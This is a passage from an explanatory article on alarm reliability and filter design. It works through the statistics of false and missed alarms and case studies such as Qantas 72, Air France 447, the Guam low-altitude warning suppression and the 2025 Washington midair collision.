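| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% |

Waiting to see whether a fault recurs is impractical when the fault is rare. NORAD's spokesmen told the Senate investigators that its computers and communications equipment might produce false information two or three times a year. At those rates, the system would have to run for 12 to 18 months without a false message before the chance of seeing none, if the fault remained, fell to 5%. Deliberately corrupting messages on a test system and checking that the receiver rejects them gives an answer much sooner.

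The 5% is the chance of 30 quiet days if the repair failed. The chance that the repair failed, given 30 quiet days, also depends on how often such repairs work. If half of them work completely and the rest do nothing, the chance that this one did nothing is about 5%. If only 1 in 10 works, because the diagnosis was little more than a guess, the chance is 31%. The same 30 quiet days are therefore much more convincing after a well-tested diagnosis.

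The old rate may be uncertain. Suppose a system gave three false alarms in the 30 days before the repair and none in the 30 days after. If the repair changed nothing, each alarm was equally likely to fall in either period, so the chance that all three would fall in the first is 1 in 8. With five alarms before the repair and none after, the chance would be 1 in 32. People also tend to order a repair after an unusually bad spell, which may end without one.

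Random timing is also an assumption. The false fire warnings from chafed wiring might occur only in rain, in which case 30 dry days without a warning would not show that the repair worked. The quiet period has to include the conditions that used to produce the alarm, in about the same proportions as before.

### How many challenge tests it must pass

A disconnected alarm would also stay quiet for 30 days, so silence cannot distinguish a repaired alarm from a dead one.

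| State of the alarm | Chance of 30 days without a false alarm | Response to a real hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 100% | Sounds |
| Not repaired | 5% | Sounds |
| Dead | 100% | Stays silent |
| Threshold set far too high | Close to 100% | Sounds only if the hazard is severe |

One challenge test exposes a completely dead alarm, but detecting a lower miss rate that is still serious takes many tests. An alarm that misses a share p of hazards passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 4.9% when p is 1% and n is 300. So if an alarm passes all 300 tests, engineers can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%.

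After n tests without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. An alarm must therefore pass about 3,000 tests without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 0.1%. For the 10% limit in HSE's scheme, 29 successful tests would be enough, provided each one includes the operator's response.

The formula applies only to independent tests. The Metro crew at Fort Totten placed a shunt near one end of the track circuit, and the circuit detected it. They could have repeated that test 300 times without discovering that the circuit missed a shunt in the middle. Tests should vary in location, severity and operating conditions, in a mix that resembles the hazards expected in use. They should include weak hazards just above the intended threshold, because an alarm that has become too insensitive will still respond to strong ones.

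Each test also has to begin at the start of the alarm chain. Pressing a button that lights the fire-warning lamp shows that the lamp works, but warming the sensing element also checks the wiring, the calibration and the threshold. If the real hazard is too dangerous to create, engineers can replay recordings of past events, as Bateman did with the Tallahassee flight path. A replay that bypasses the sensor doesn't test it, so the sensor needs a separate test.

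One miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Bringing it back to 1% takes about 473 tests in total, with no further misses. If engineers change the alarm after a miss, the count should start again, because the earlier tests measured a different alarm.

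## Designing a filter and calculating what it hides

When a repair will take months, or there is nothing to repair, engineers can install a filter, which is a rule that discards some of the sensor's signals before they reach the alarm. They can estimate in advance how many alarms the filter will delay or prevent if they know how the readings behave in normal operation and during the hazard.

### Six common filters

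| Filter | Rule | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Sound only above a higher value | Weak hazards |
| Deadband | Sound at one value and clear only at a lower one | A second hazard that begins before the alarm has cleared |
| Delay | Sound only after n consecutive readings exceed the limit | Brief hazards, and the start of every hazard |
| Averaging | Compare the mean of several readings with the limit | Brief hazards |
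| Agreement | Sound only if, for example, two of three sensors exceed the limit | Hazards that reach only one sensor |
| Rejection of invalid values | Ignore readings that look impossible or unreliable | Hazards that make the readings look unreliable |

A deadband prevents chattering, in which an alarm repeatedly sounds and clears because the reading hovers around the limit. If a boiler alarm sounds at 100 °C and clears only below 95 °C, small fluctuations around 100 °C set it off once instead of dozens of times. A deadband doesn't delay the first alarm, so it has little downside.

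*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) lists chattering due to noise and disturbance as one of four main causes of alarm overload in industrial plants. The others are wrongly configured alarm variables, alarms designed in isolation from related variables, and faults that spread through physical connections and set off alarms elsewhere. A deadband or a delay will not correct a wrongly configured alarm or stop a fault from spreading.

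Averaging can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. In the first section's threshold example (harmless readings centred on 0, hazards on 2, threshold at 1), both error rates were 15.9%. Averaging each block of four independent readings halves the scatter and cuts both rates to 2.3%, as the repair did, but the miss rate falls this far only for hazards that last through all four readings. A hazard that lasts for one reading raises the average by 0.5 instead of 2, so the alarm misses it 84% of the time, compared with 15.9% without the filter.

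An average also hides some lasting hazards. If a machine starts to shake, its measured position may swing widely without changing the mean. Roohi and Chen, in *Performance Assessment and Design of Quadratic Alarm Filters*, note that linear filters, which include averages, detect changes in the mean but not in the variation. Quadratic filters, which also use the squares of the readings, can detect both.

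Requiring agreement between sensors can work even better. Suppose each of three sensors falsely exceeds the limit 2% of the time and detects a hazard 90% of the time. If the alarm sounds only when at least two exceed the limit, false alarms fall to 0.12% and misses to 2.8%, without waiting for further readings. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If ice blocks all three, they may all give the same wrong reading.

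### Calculating the effect of a delay

The delay filter sounds the alarm when the last n readings have all exceeded the limit. It is simple enough to analyse exactly. Suppose readings are independent, and each exceeds the limit with probability p in normal operation and q during a hazard.

In normal operation, the chance that the alarm sounds at any given moment is pⁿ. During a hazard it is qⁿ, so the alarm is silent at a given moment with probability 1 − qⁿ.

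The average wait takes one more step to derive. Let Eₙ be the mean number of readings until n in a row exceed the limit. It takes Eₙ₋₁ readings on average to get n − 1 in a row. The next reading completes the run with probability q. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again. Therefore

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − q)Eₙ, which gives Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/q.

Since E₀ is zero,

Eₙ = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁿ = (1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q)qⁿ).

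The same formula gives the mean wait for a false alarm when p replaces q. The table uses p = 0.02, q = 0.9 and one reading per second.

| n | Chance of a false alarm at a given moment | Mean time to the first false alarm | Chance of silence at a given moment in a hazard | Mean readings until the alarm sounds in a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 seconds | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 42.5 minutes | 19% | 2.3 |
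| 3 | 0.0008% | 35 hours | 27% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.00000032% | 10 years | 41% | 6.9 |

Delays are popular because waiting for three readings instead of one cuts the false-alarm probability by a factor of 2,500 and adds less than three seconds to the average response.

Process engineers use the same three measures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems Based on FAR, MAR, and AAD*, assess alarms by their false alarm rate, missed alarm rate and averaged alarm delay. They study how to calculate each one for a plain threshold and for alarms with a delay before sounding or clearing. *Evidence updating with static and dynamical performance analyses for industrial alarm system design* discusses a more elaborate filter that significantly reduces both false and missed alarms but lengthens the average delay.

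The share of hazards that the alarm misses altogether depends on how long the hazards last, so it can't be read from the 27% in the table. If a hazard continues, an alarm that is silent now will probably sound a few readings later.

| Readings the hazard lasts | Missed without a filter | Missed when three in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 20% |
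| 6 | 0.0001% | 5% |
| 10 | Practically none | 0.5% |

These figures exclude the rare case in which a false reading just before the hazard helps complete the run. A designer needs to know the shortest hazard that matters, because a filter tested only on hazards lasting ten readings will seem almost harmless even if it misses every hazard lasting two.

The designer also needs to know how much time people have to respond. The alarm takes an average of 3.7 readings to sound, but a plan that allows only four will fail for one hazard in five. To be 95% sure that the alarm has sounded, the designer has to allow seven. How long seven readings take depends on the sensor, and whether that is soon enough depends on the hazard. A one-second delay hardly matters for a slowly filling tank but matters a great deal on the road, where Uber used one in an automated test car.

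A less strict rule may be a better compromise. If the alarm sounds when any three of the last five readings exceed the limit, the false-alarm probability at a given moment is about 0.008%, roughly ten times the probability for three in a row. But once a hazard has lasted five readings, the chance that the alarm is silent at a given moment drops from 27% to under 1%, because one low reading no longer resets the count.

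### When false readings come in runs

The delay formula multiplies p by itself on the assumption that false readings are independent. For many faults, they are not. If a chafed wire makes bad contact for several seconds, one false reading makes the next much more likely.

Suppose false readings still make up 2% of the total, but each one has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The chance that the last three readings were all false is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.28%. The filter removes only about a third of the false-alarm time, instead of nearly all of it.

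In general, if r is the chance that another false reading follows a false one, the false-alarm probability is p × rⁿ⁻¹.

| Chance that another false reading follows | False-alarm probability with n = 3 | Reduction from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent readings) | 0.0008% | 2,500 times |
| 50% | 0.5% | 4 times |
| 80% | 1.28% | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 1.8% | 1.1 times |

An engineer might respond by lengthening the delay. With r at 80%, the alarm would need a run of about 36 readings over the limit to suppress false alarms as well as three did when readings were independent. If readings during a hazard are still independent and exceed the limit 90% of the time, the average wait for 36 in a row is about 434 readings. At one reading a second, the alarm would be more than seven minutes late on average.

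Tulsyan and Gopaluni (2019), in *Univariate model-based deadband alarm design for nonlinear processes*, write that standard alarm design methods assume that the data are uncorrelated and that their statistical behaviour does not change over time (stationarity). They developed a method that relaxes both assumptions. A developing fault can violate both, since it produces runs of false readings that may grow longer as the fault worsens.

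Before choosing a delay, engineers can check for runs by counting what fraction of the false readings in the stored data are followed by another false reading. If that fraction is close to p, a short delay will work well. If it is much higher, something is holding the reading above the limit, and finding the cause will probably help more than lengthening the delay. Even if a delay works at first, engineers should repeat the count, because a filter designed for isolated false readings may fail when they become frequent.

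### Qantas flight 72: spikes that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly pitched down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary of its investigation, reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened.

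The aircraft's flight computers had responded to a false reading of its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the computers automatically lower the nose when they detect it. A false detection was dangerous in itself because the system moved the controls without waiting for a human response.

Three separate units supplied the angle of attack to the computers. With three values, designers commonly use the middle one, because a single wrong value then has little effect. The A330's computers did this for most measurements but not for the angle of attack. As the ATSB explains, one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both sensors on the right could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong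 even if the left sensor was correct.

The computers instead averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right. They also limited how quickly the average could change and filtered out sudden errors as follows:

1. The computers compared all three values 25 times a second.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers stopped using the current values and kept the last good one for 1.2 seconds.
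3. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. If the difference ended sooner, they kept the unit. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they accepted the next values from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third or limiting the change.

A single spike (a brief, large error) therefore had no effect, but the computers accepted a second spike as genuine if it was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first.

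About two minutes before the aircraft pitched down, unit 1 began sending spikes in many of its measurements, labelled as valid data. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers used the average, about 26 degrees. They moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, 10 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his control stick almost immediately, but his input could not affect the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

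The filter had stopped almost all the other spikes. The flight recorder registered 42 spikes in the angle of attack, and there were probably more, because the recorder took one sample a second while the unit sent 16 values a second. The unit had produced similar errors on the same aircraft in September 2006, with false stall warnings over 30 minutes and no reported effect on the flight path.

Good performance against single spikes was not enough. If spikes are present at random 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance that one is present each time the computers finish a 1.2-second hold. After 100 holds, the chance that at least one spike has got through is 63%. Airbus had known since the design stage that spikes could occur on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight.

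The 1.2-second hold was a remedy for an earlier problem. The first version of the rule came from the smaller Airbus A320 and had no hold. During a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus redesigned the rule and added the hold. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a fresh value before they could start another hold. That requirement limited how long the aircraft could fly on outdated information, but it also allowed the computers to accept a spike as the fresh value.

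Airbus tested the new rule against the problem that had prompted it and repeated its earlier tests. In its safety assessment, it identified one way that wrong angle data could force the nose down, which was for two units to fail at the same time. It estimated the probability of this at less than one in a billion per flight hour. The assessment did not cover two spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart.

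The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found the gap by systematically checking how the rule handled every type of input, especially when it switched modes. That would be a huge task for a whole flight control system but a reasonable one for a small change. Testing pairs of spikes at spacings up to two seconds, in 40-millisecond steps, would take only 50 runs for each spike length. It was harder to think of testing pairs at all, because nobody had seen a unit produce spikes so often.

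### Changing a filter when the trigger is unknown

Investigators never found out what set off the spikes. They concluded that the unit's processor had probably labelled the value of another measurement as angle of attack. They considered a software error, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including signals from a naval transmitter in the area, and judged each unlikely. They could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a circuit.

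The fault had appeared only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. Without knowing the mechanism, the maker could do little to redesign the unit to prevent the fault. It agreed instead to improve the unit's self-tests so they would be more likely to detect it.

According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, a record of the safety actions, Airbus's new filter dropped the 1.2-second hold and added further checks on whether the three values were consistent. It also monitored each value for oscillation. If a value oscillated in a way that indicated a fault, the computers would reject air data from the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight and stop the false stall warnings that unit caused.

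Correcting the filter repaired one of the pitch-down's two causes. Investigators could not explain the spikes, but they knew the filter accepted them because of a design error, which Airbus could reproduce in simulation. The correction therefore differed from the response at Davis-Besse, where staff treated the symptom while the reactor head corroded.

The change also did not depend on finding the trigger. Bad data from one unit would have the same form whether a particle or a loose connection had caused it, and two healthy units remained to supply the correct angle. Similarly, a new message format at NORAD protected against failures in circuits that nobody could yet identify. The remaining drawback is that the computers may reject a healthy unit, which leaves less protection if another fails later in the flight.

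While Airbus developed the new software, it used a crew procedure as a compensating measure, a second safeguard that covers a weakness until the repair is ready. Eight days after the accident, it told crews how to switch off a unit that showed the associated fault message, and it revised the procedure after another aircraft had the same fault that December. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the software by November 2009.

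The ATSB calculated that one such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours was within the acceptable range for an event of this severity, which is no more than about one in 10 million hours under the certification guidance. But a single event is weak evidence for a rate. By the method used for challenge tests in the previous section, the 95% upper limit is about 1.7 events per 10 million hours, slightly outside that range. The ATSB still called the design limitation "very undesirable" and did not treat the calculation as a reason to keep the old rule.

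### Alarms that fall silent when the data look unreliable

Less than eight months later, another A330 crashed after a filter made the opposite error and discarded readings that indicated a real hazard. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 as it flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

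According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a limit. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats every angle as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The sensors need enough airflow to give a valid measurement, and the BEA says the rule exists "especially to prevent spurious warnings". The rule makes sense for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, where the wings cannot stall but the sensors may point in any direction.

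In flight, the rule had a different effect:

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects after the probes ice up; the pilot raises the nose | Sounds briefly twice |
| 2:10:51 | The angle of attack is about 6 degrees and increasing | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:45 | The angle exceeds 40 degrees and all the recorded speeds become invalid | Stops after 54 seconds |
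| About 2:12:17 | The pilot lowers the nose; the angle decreases and the speeds become valid | Sounds again |

The warning therefore stopped as the stall deepened and returned when the pilot correctly began to lower the nose. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

The rule treated a low measured speed as proof of too little airflow. But when the warning stopped, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, which is almost 99 knots before counting any forward movement. The stall had made the measured speeds unreliable, so they read below 60 knots and the rule silenced the warning.

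It is much less certain that this silence caused the crash. The crew had not responded effectively to 54 seconds of continuous warning. According to the BEA, the warning's repeated stopping and starting may have made it considerably harder for the captain to analyse the situation when he returned to the cockpit, but by then it was doubtless too late to recover. The agency also found that the drop in measured speed had cut short one of the first warnings, which should have sounded for several seconds. The crew still had time to recover at that point, but nobody can show that a few more seconds of warning would have changed their response.

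False alarms may also have contributed by leading pilots to distrust the stall warning. The BEA found that on earlier flights where stall warnings had coincided with faulty speed readings at cruising height, crews tended to dismiss the warnings as spurious. Turbulence can briefly set off a stall warning without endangering the aircraft. The pilots of Qantas 72, flying the same type of aircraft, had at least ten false stall warnings in two minutes. Pilots almost never encounter the warning in training or normal flight, so a few false ones could make up most of their experience of it.

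The BEA suggested that it might help to keep the stall warning working continuously when speed measurements are disrupted. Flying, a US aviation magazine, reports that the agency recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low airspeeds.

A designer has alternatives to silencing an alarm when a reading becomes invalid. The alarm could keep its last state, so that a stall warning already sounding in flight continues until a valid reading shows that the angle of attack is safe. The system could show the crew a separate message that the stall warning is unavailable. It could also check other evidence before rejecting the reading, such as whether the aircraft is on the ground or how fast it is descending. A fail-safe track circuit similarly treats a lost signal as a sign that a train is present.

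Each alternative can produce false alarms of its own. Holding a stall warning in its last state when the data become invalid would prolong a false warning that was already sounding, though it would not add false warnings on the ground, where the warning has not started.

A requirement for good data may also have mattered at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026. According to preliminary findings, a system meant to alert controllers to runway conflicts gave no alert before a collision because it could not form a high-confidence track, a reliable record of an object's position and movement. It is unclear whether the designers set that requirement to reduce false alerts. They may have set it because a system cannot predict a collision without a reasonable estimate of where each object is going.

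## Limiting where and for how long an alarm is suppressed

An organisation that has to suppress an alarm can limit the danger by suppressing it only in the place that produces the false alarms and ending the suppression on a fixed date. The FAA did neither on Guam, where a temporary setting disabled almost all of a low-altitude warning for two and a half years. The designers of airliners' collision warnings limited them openly and for a known reason, but nobody adjusted the limit when the technology improved.

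### The low-altitude warning at Guam

The minimum safe altitude warning is software in air traffic control radar that alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low for the terrain, or soon will be, so that they can warn the pilots. The FAA developed it after an airliner crashed near Miami in December 1972. A controller had seen the airliner's altitude displayed as 900 feet but did not think the plane was in immediate danger, partly because the equipment sometimes displayed wrong readings.

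The FAA installed the warning at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers came to regard many of its alerts as false. In March 1993, technicians prepared new settings that restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered 3.6% of the original area, all of it over the sea. An aircraft flying towards the island at 300 knots would cross the ring in 12 seconds, and the warning would no longer cover it after that.

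The FAA's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology*, which the NTSB published in 1997, describes the change as temporary until someone found a better solution. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to it, but nobody documented the agreement. An FAA order allowed staff to inhibit the warning temporarily and called for a brief written report whenever they did. When accident investigators asked why the change had been made, the FAA could give no specific reasons.

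The NTSB's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), also covers the FAA's wider work on these warnings. In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City hit transmission cables in an area where the FAA had inhibited the warning to reduce false alerts. The NTSB recommended keeping such areas as small as possible. The table lists the FAA's response to this recommendation and a later one alongside events at Guam.

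| Date | At Guam | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | Technicians prepare the ring settings | |
| October 1993 | | The FAA reports new guidance on keeping inhibited areas small |
| January 1994 | The new software arrives | The NTSB accepts the guidance and closes its recommendation |
| February 1995 | The ring takes effect | |
| July 1995 | Evaluators report that the warning is inhibited, but require no action | A national review of warning settings reaches Guam |
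| January 1996 | | The FAA reports that the national review is complete |
| April 1996 | New software takes effect with the same ring | The NTSB accepts the review and closes its recommendation |
| April 1997 | Evaluators do not mention the ring | |
| 6 August 1997 | Korean Air flight 801 crashes | |
| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restores the warning | |

The national review followed a 1994 crash near Washington Dulles airport, where the software had stored a runway in the wrong position. The FAA reported that it had checked the alignment of the runway warning areas at all 190 facilities. Guam's software could pass that check because its warning area was correctly aligned, even though it ignored every aircraft there.

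The July 1995 evaluators noticed the suppression. An FAA representative later explained that there was no "established policy" for operating the warning, so the evaluators listed its status as information only. The ring survived two evaluations, the national review and a software update. If each had an independent, even chance of ending it, all four would have failed to do so only about 6% of the time. They more likely failed for a common reason, such as the lack of any rule making someone responsible for dealing with the suppression.

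### Korean Air flight 801

On the night of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approached Guam in rain. The radio signal that normally guides pilots down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps and check their position at each one. The captain descended too early, and the aircraft hit high ground about 3 nautical miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

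The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check him. Fatigue and inadequate training contributed to those failures. The board also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning and failing to manage the system adequately.

In a simulation with the original settings, the warning sounded 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The approach controller would have had to call the airport tower, and the tower controller would then have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill.

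That conclusion depends on everyone responding promptly. The approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight after transferring it to the tower. A separate radar system displayed a silent warning about 6 seconds before the crash, and he did not notice it. The suppressed warning would have come earlier and been audible, but under the original settings it would also have sounded often, so he might have learned to ignore it. The captain did not react properly to the calls from the aircraft's ground proximity warning system.

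A warning with better settings would have had a better chance, and the FAA had one running 17 days after the crash. In October it still averaged about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which the FAA was working to reduce. Neither the chronology nor the accident report gives the number before the suppression, so it is unclear how much the new settings helped. Still, the FAA had used the ring for 30 months, although it could produce a usable alternative in less than three weeks.

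### What the FAA found at other sites

After the crash, the FAA checked the warning at its other radar sites. The table combines the results from the FAA chronology and the NTSB report.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Recertification of the warning at all 193 sites | At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar |
| Reports of problem areas from site managers | Aspen, Colorado, and Palm Springs, California, had large numbers of low-altitude alarms |
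| Test flights at 23 sites | At Florence, South Carolina, the warning did not work in an area that nobody had known about |
| Detailed review of 10 sites, with a staff survey | One tower and two approach control facilities had the wrong warning altitudes |

The altitude errors occurred because confusing documentation led staff to enter heights above the ground where the software required heights above sea level. At two of the three facilities, this put the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low. Nobody there had intended to suppress warnings, but an aircraft could have descended dangerously far before one sounded.

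The hidden area at Florence was discovered only when an aircraft flew through it. Until then, inspections of new radars had not required testing the warning, either on the ground or in flight. If the other 170 sites had such areas at the same rate as the 23 in the flight tests, they would have had about seven more. One discovery is a weak basis for that estimate, especially if the FAA chose the 23 sites because it already suspected problems.

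### A documented limit and the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided at night near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a deliberate limit on the jet's collision warning system.

The system, TCAS II, gives two levels of warning. A traffic advisory calls out "Traffic, traffic" and marks the other aircraft on a display, to help the pilots find it. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or level off. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but airlines train them to obey a resolution advisory immediately.

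To prevent nuisance alerts, TCAS II withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground in descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. Traffic advisories continue, but are not spoken below 400 feet in descent. The display shows "TA ONLY" to indicate that the system will give no instructions. This suppression is much better controlled than the one at Guam, because it covers only a small part of each flight, leaves a lesser warning in place and is visible to the crew.

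The jet was below the limit as it approached the runway. Its crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to manoeuvre, and they did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact. Wagner (2026) told the board in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS had worked as designed.

The reason for the altitude limits had partly disappeared. Early versions of the system sometimes told arriving pilots to avoid aircraft that were waiting on the ground to take off. Transponders are radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. Newer ones can also report whether the aircraft is on the ground, so designers could have reduced these false alerts directly, but according to the NTSB, the altitude limits "were never adjusted".

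The controllers had a separate conflict alert, which sounded about 26 seconds before the collision. It flashed beside both aircraft on the radar display, but it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Controllers said they heard it often, sometimes for aircraft on diverging paths or conflicts they had already dealt with. It activated five times in the 18 minutes before the accident.

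Neither crew received a safety alert from the tower. The controller's alarm sounded too often to show which conflicts were urgent, but it is hard to tell how much this contributed to the missing alerts, because that one controller was handling both helicopter and airliner traffic, and the NTSB found that the high workload had degraded performance. The pilots' own alarm, which had a strict limit, gave them too little warning.

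The limits of both aircraft's warning systems contributed to the accident. The probable cause included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to act on earlier warnings, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

### What a lower limit might have done

The successor to TCAS II is ACAS X, which also uses the positions that other aircraft broadcast by radio. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and developers are still working on ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters. Investigators simulated both in the circumstances of the collision, and Wagner reports the results.

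| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with the existing altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but still no instruction |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 90% |
| A development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS II unchanged | Risk of a near collision falls by more than 50% |

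A better detector would therefore have helped the jet's crew only modestly under the old limit. But these simulations tested only one type of encounter, so they do not show how many unnecessary instructions a 300-foot limit would produce on ordinary landings, when a sudden order to climb could make a crew abandon a safe approach. ACAS Xa may make a lower limit more practical, because it cut the overall rate of alerts by 65% in FAA studies cited by the NTSB.

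In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS Xa and, if they proved safe, to require them on aircraft that now have to carry TCAS. It also recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft, adding the other aircraft's position to spoken advisories, and fitting ACAS Xr to helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard is ready. For controllers, it recommended alerts that reflect how severe a conflict is, and training in how to use them.

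The FAA had already changed the airspace in March 2025, when it removed the stretch of helicopter route near the accident site from its charts and barred the use of two runways during certain helicopter operations nearby. Changes to the warnings had made less progress. The standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but the NTSB reported in January 2026 that no system was in operational use. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and no US rule required airlines to switch.

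According to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the US airline pilots' union ALPA, the Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025 that would equip more aircraft with receivers that pick up other aircraft's position broadcasts. These receivers can show pilots nearby traffic, and some give spoken alerts, but they do not issue instructions to manoeuvre. They would add a safeguard at low altitude without changing the limit on resolution advisories.

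### Eight controls

The main standard for process alarms has rules for recording alarms that operators hide and for returning them to service. The accident records show why suppression needs such rules and suggest eight controls.

1. Write down the reason, with the evidence for it. The FAA could not explain the Guam settings four years after technicians prepared them. The record should include the number of nuisance alarms beforehand, so that a later reviewer can tell whether the problem remains.
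2. Name one owner. Three FAA offices took part in the Guam agreement, but apparently none of them had the job of ending it. In the FAA's survey after the crash, air traffic staff disagreed about who had the authority to change the settings.
3. Set an expiry date, after which the alarm comes back unless the owner renews the suppression. The "temporary" ring at Guam had no end date, so it continued whenever people forgot about it or left it to someone else.
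4. Use the narrowest scope that solves the problem. At Guam the suppression covered more than 96% of the warning's area, including the only places where an aircraft could hit the island.
5. Provide a compensating measure and check that it works when the hazard is most likely. At Washington, the helicopter crew were responsible for seeing and avoiding the jet, but at night they reported it in sight without positively identifying it. An application on their tablets could have given an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the sound.
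6. Tell everyone who relies on the alarm. The 1995 evaluation at Guam refers to a notice to pilots, but neither the FAA nor the NTSB could find one. At Aspen, where false alerts had also led the FAA to take the warning out of service, it had notified pilots.
7. Require a fresh approval at each change of software or equipment. Technicians copied the Guam ring into the 1996 software. At Fayetteville the equipment changed but the settings did not.
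8. Run regular challenge tests from the start of the alarm chain. A daily check of the loudspeaker could not have revealed the ring at Guam or the hidden area at Florence, because the loudspeaker worked.

Tests also have to check that the alarm reaches the person who should respond. In October 1996 a light aircraft crashed in Maryland after the low-altitude warning had activated four times. Controllers did not recall seeing or hearing it. An investigator later found that the radar room's only loudspeaker for these warnings was covered with heavy paper and what looked like masking tape. The FAA then ordered supervisors to check the loudspeakers on every shift.

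Two years after the crash, Guam had another gap in its warning system. In September 1999 the FAA told the NTSB that the airport tower was receiving audible warnings, but it was not. The tower had the equipment, but the warning would sound there only if the approach controllers electronically transferred responsibility for the aircraft, which they did not do. The FAA discovered this in October, after the NTSB asked about it, and reconfigured the system so that the alarm sounded in both the tower and the approach control facility.

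### Choosing the scope and the expiry date

Suppose a low-altitude warning gives 100 nuisance alarms a day, and one approach route accounts for 80 of them but only 10% of the real hazards. Suppressing the warning on that route removes 80 nuisance alarms a day and hides 10% of the hazards. Extending the suppression to the whole area removes only 20 more nuisance alarms but hides the other 90% of the hazards.

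| Area suppressed | Nuisance alarms removed per day | Real hazards hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One approach route | 80 | 10% |
| Everywhere | 100 | 100% |

The first step removes 8 alarms for each percentage point of hazards it hides, and the extension removes about 0.2. Suppressing alarms by location works less well if nuisance alarms and real hazards come from the same place, as they may when an approach crosses high ground. If the noisy route accounted for 60% of the hazards, suppressing the warning there would hide most of the hazards it was meant to detect. Limiting the suppression in another way, for example by weather, altitude or type of warning, would then be better.

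The expiry date limits how long a suppression can outlast the need for it. Suppose reviewers check a suppression once a year and have a 50% chance each time of noticing that it is obsolete. If the need ends at a random point in the year, the suppression lasts another 18 months on average. With a 90-day expiry and a 50% chance each time that staff renew it without thinking, the average falls to about four and a half months. If nobody renews it, it ends at the first expiry date.

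### A sample suppression record

This record is for an invented airport where aircraft level off before crossing a ridge. The warning software assumes they will keep descending, so it predicts they will be too low.

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
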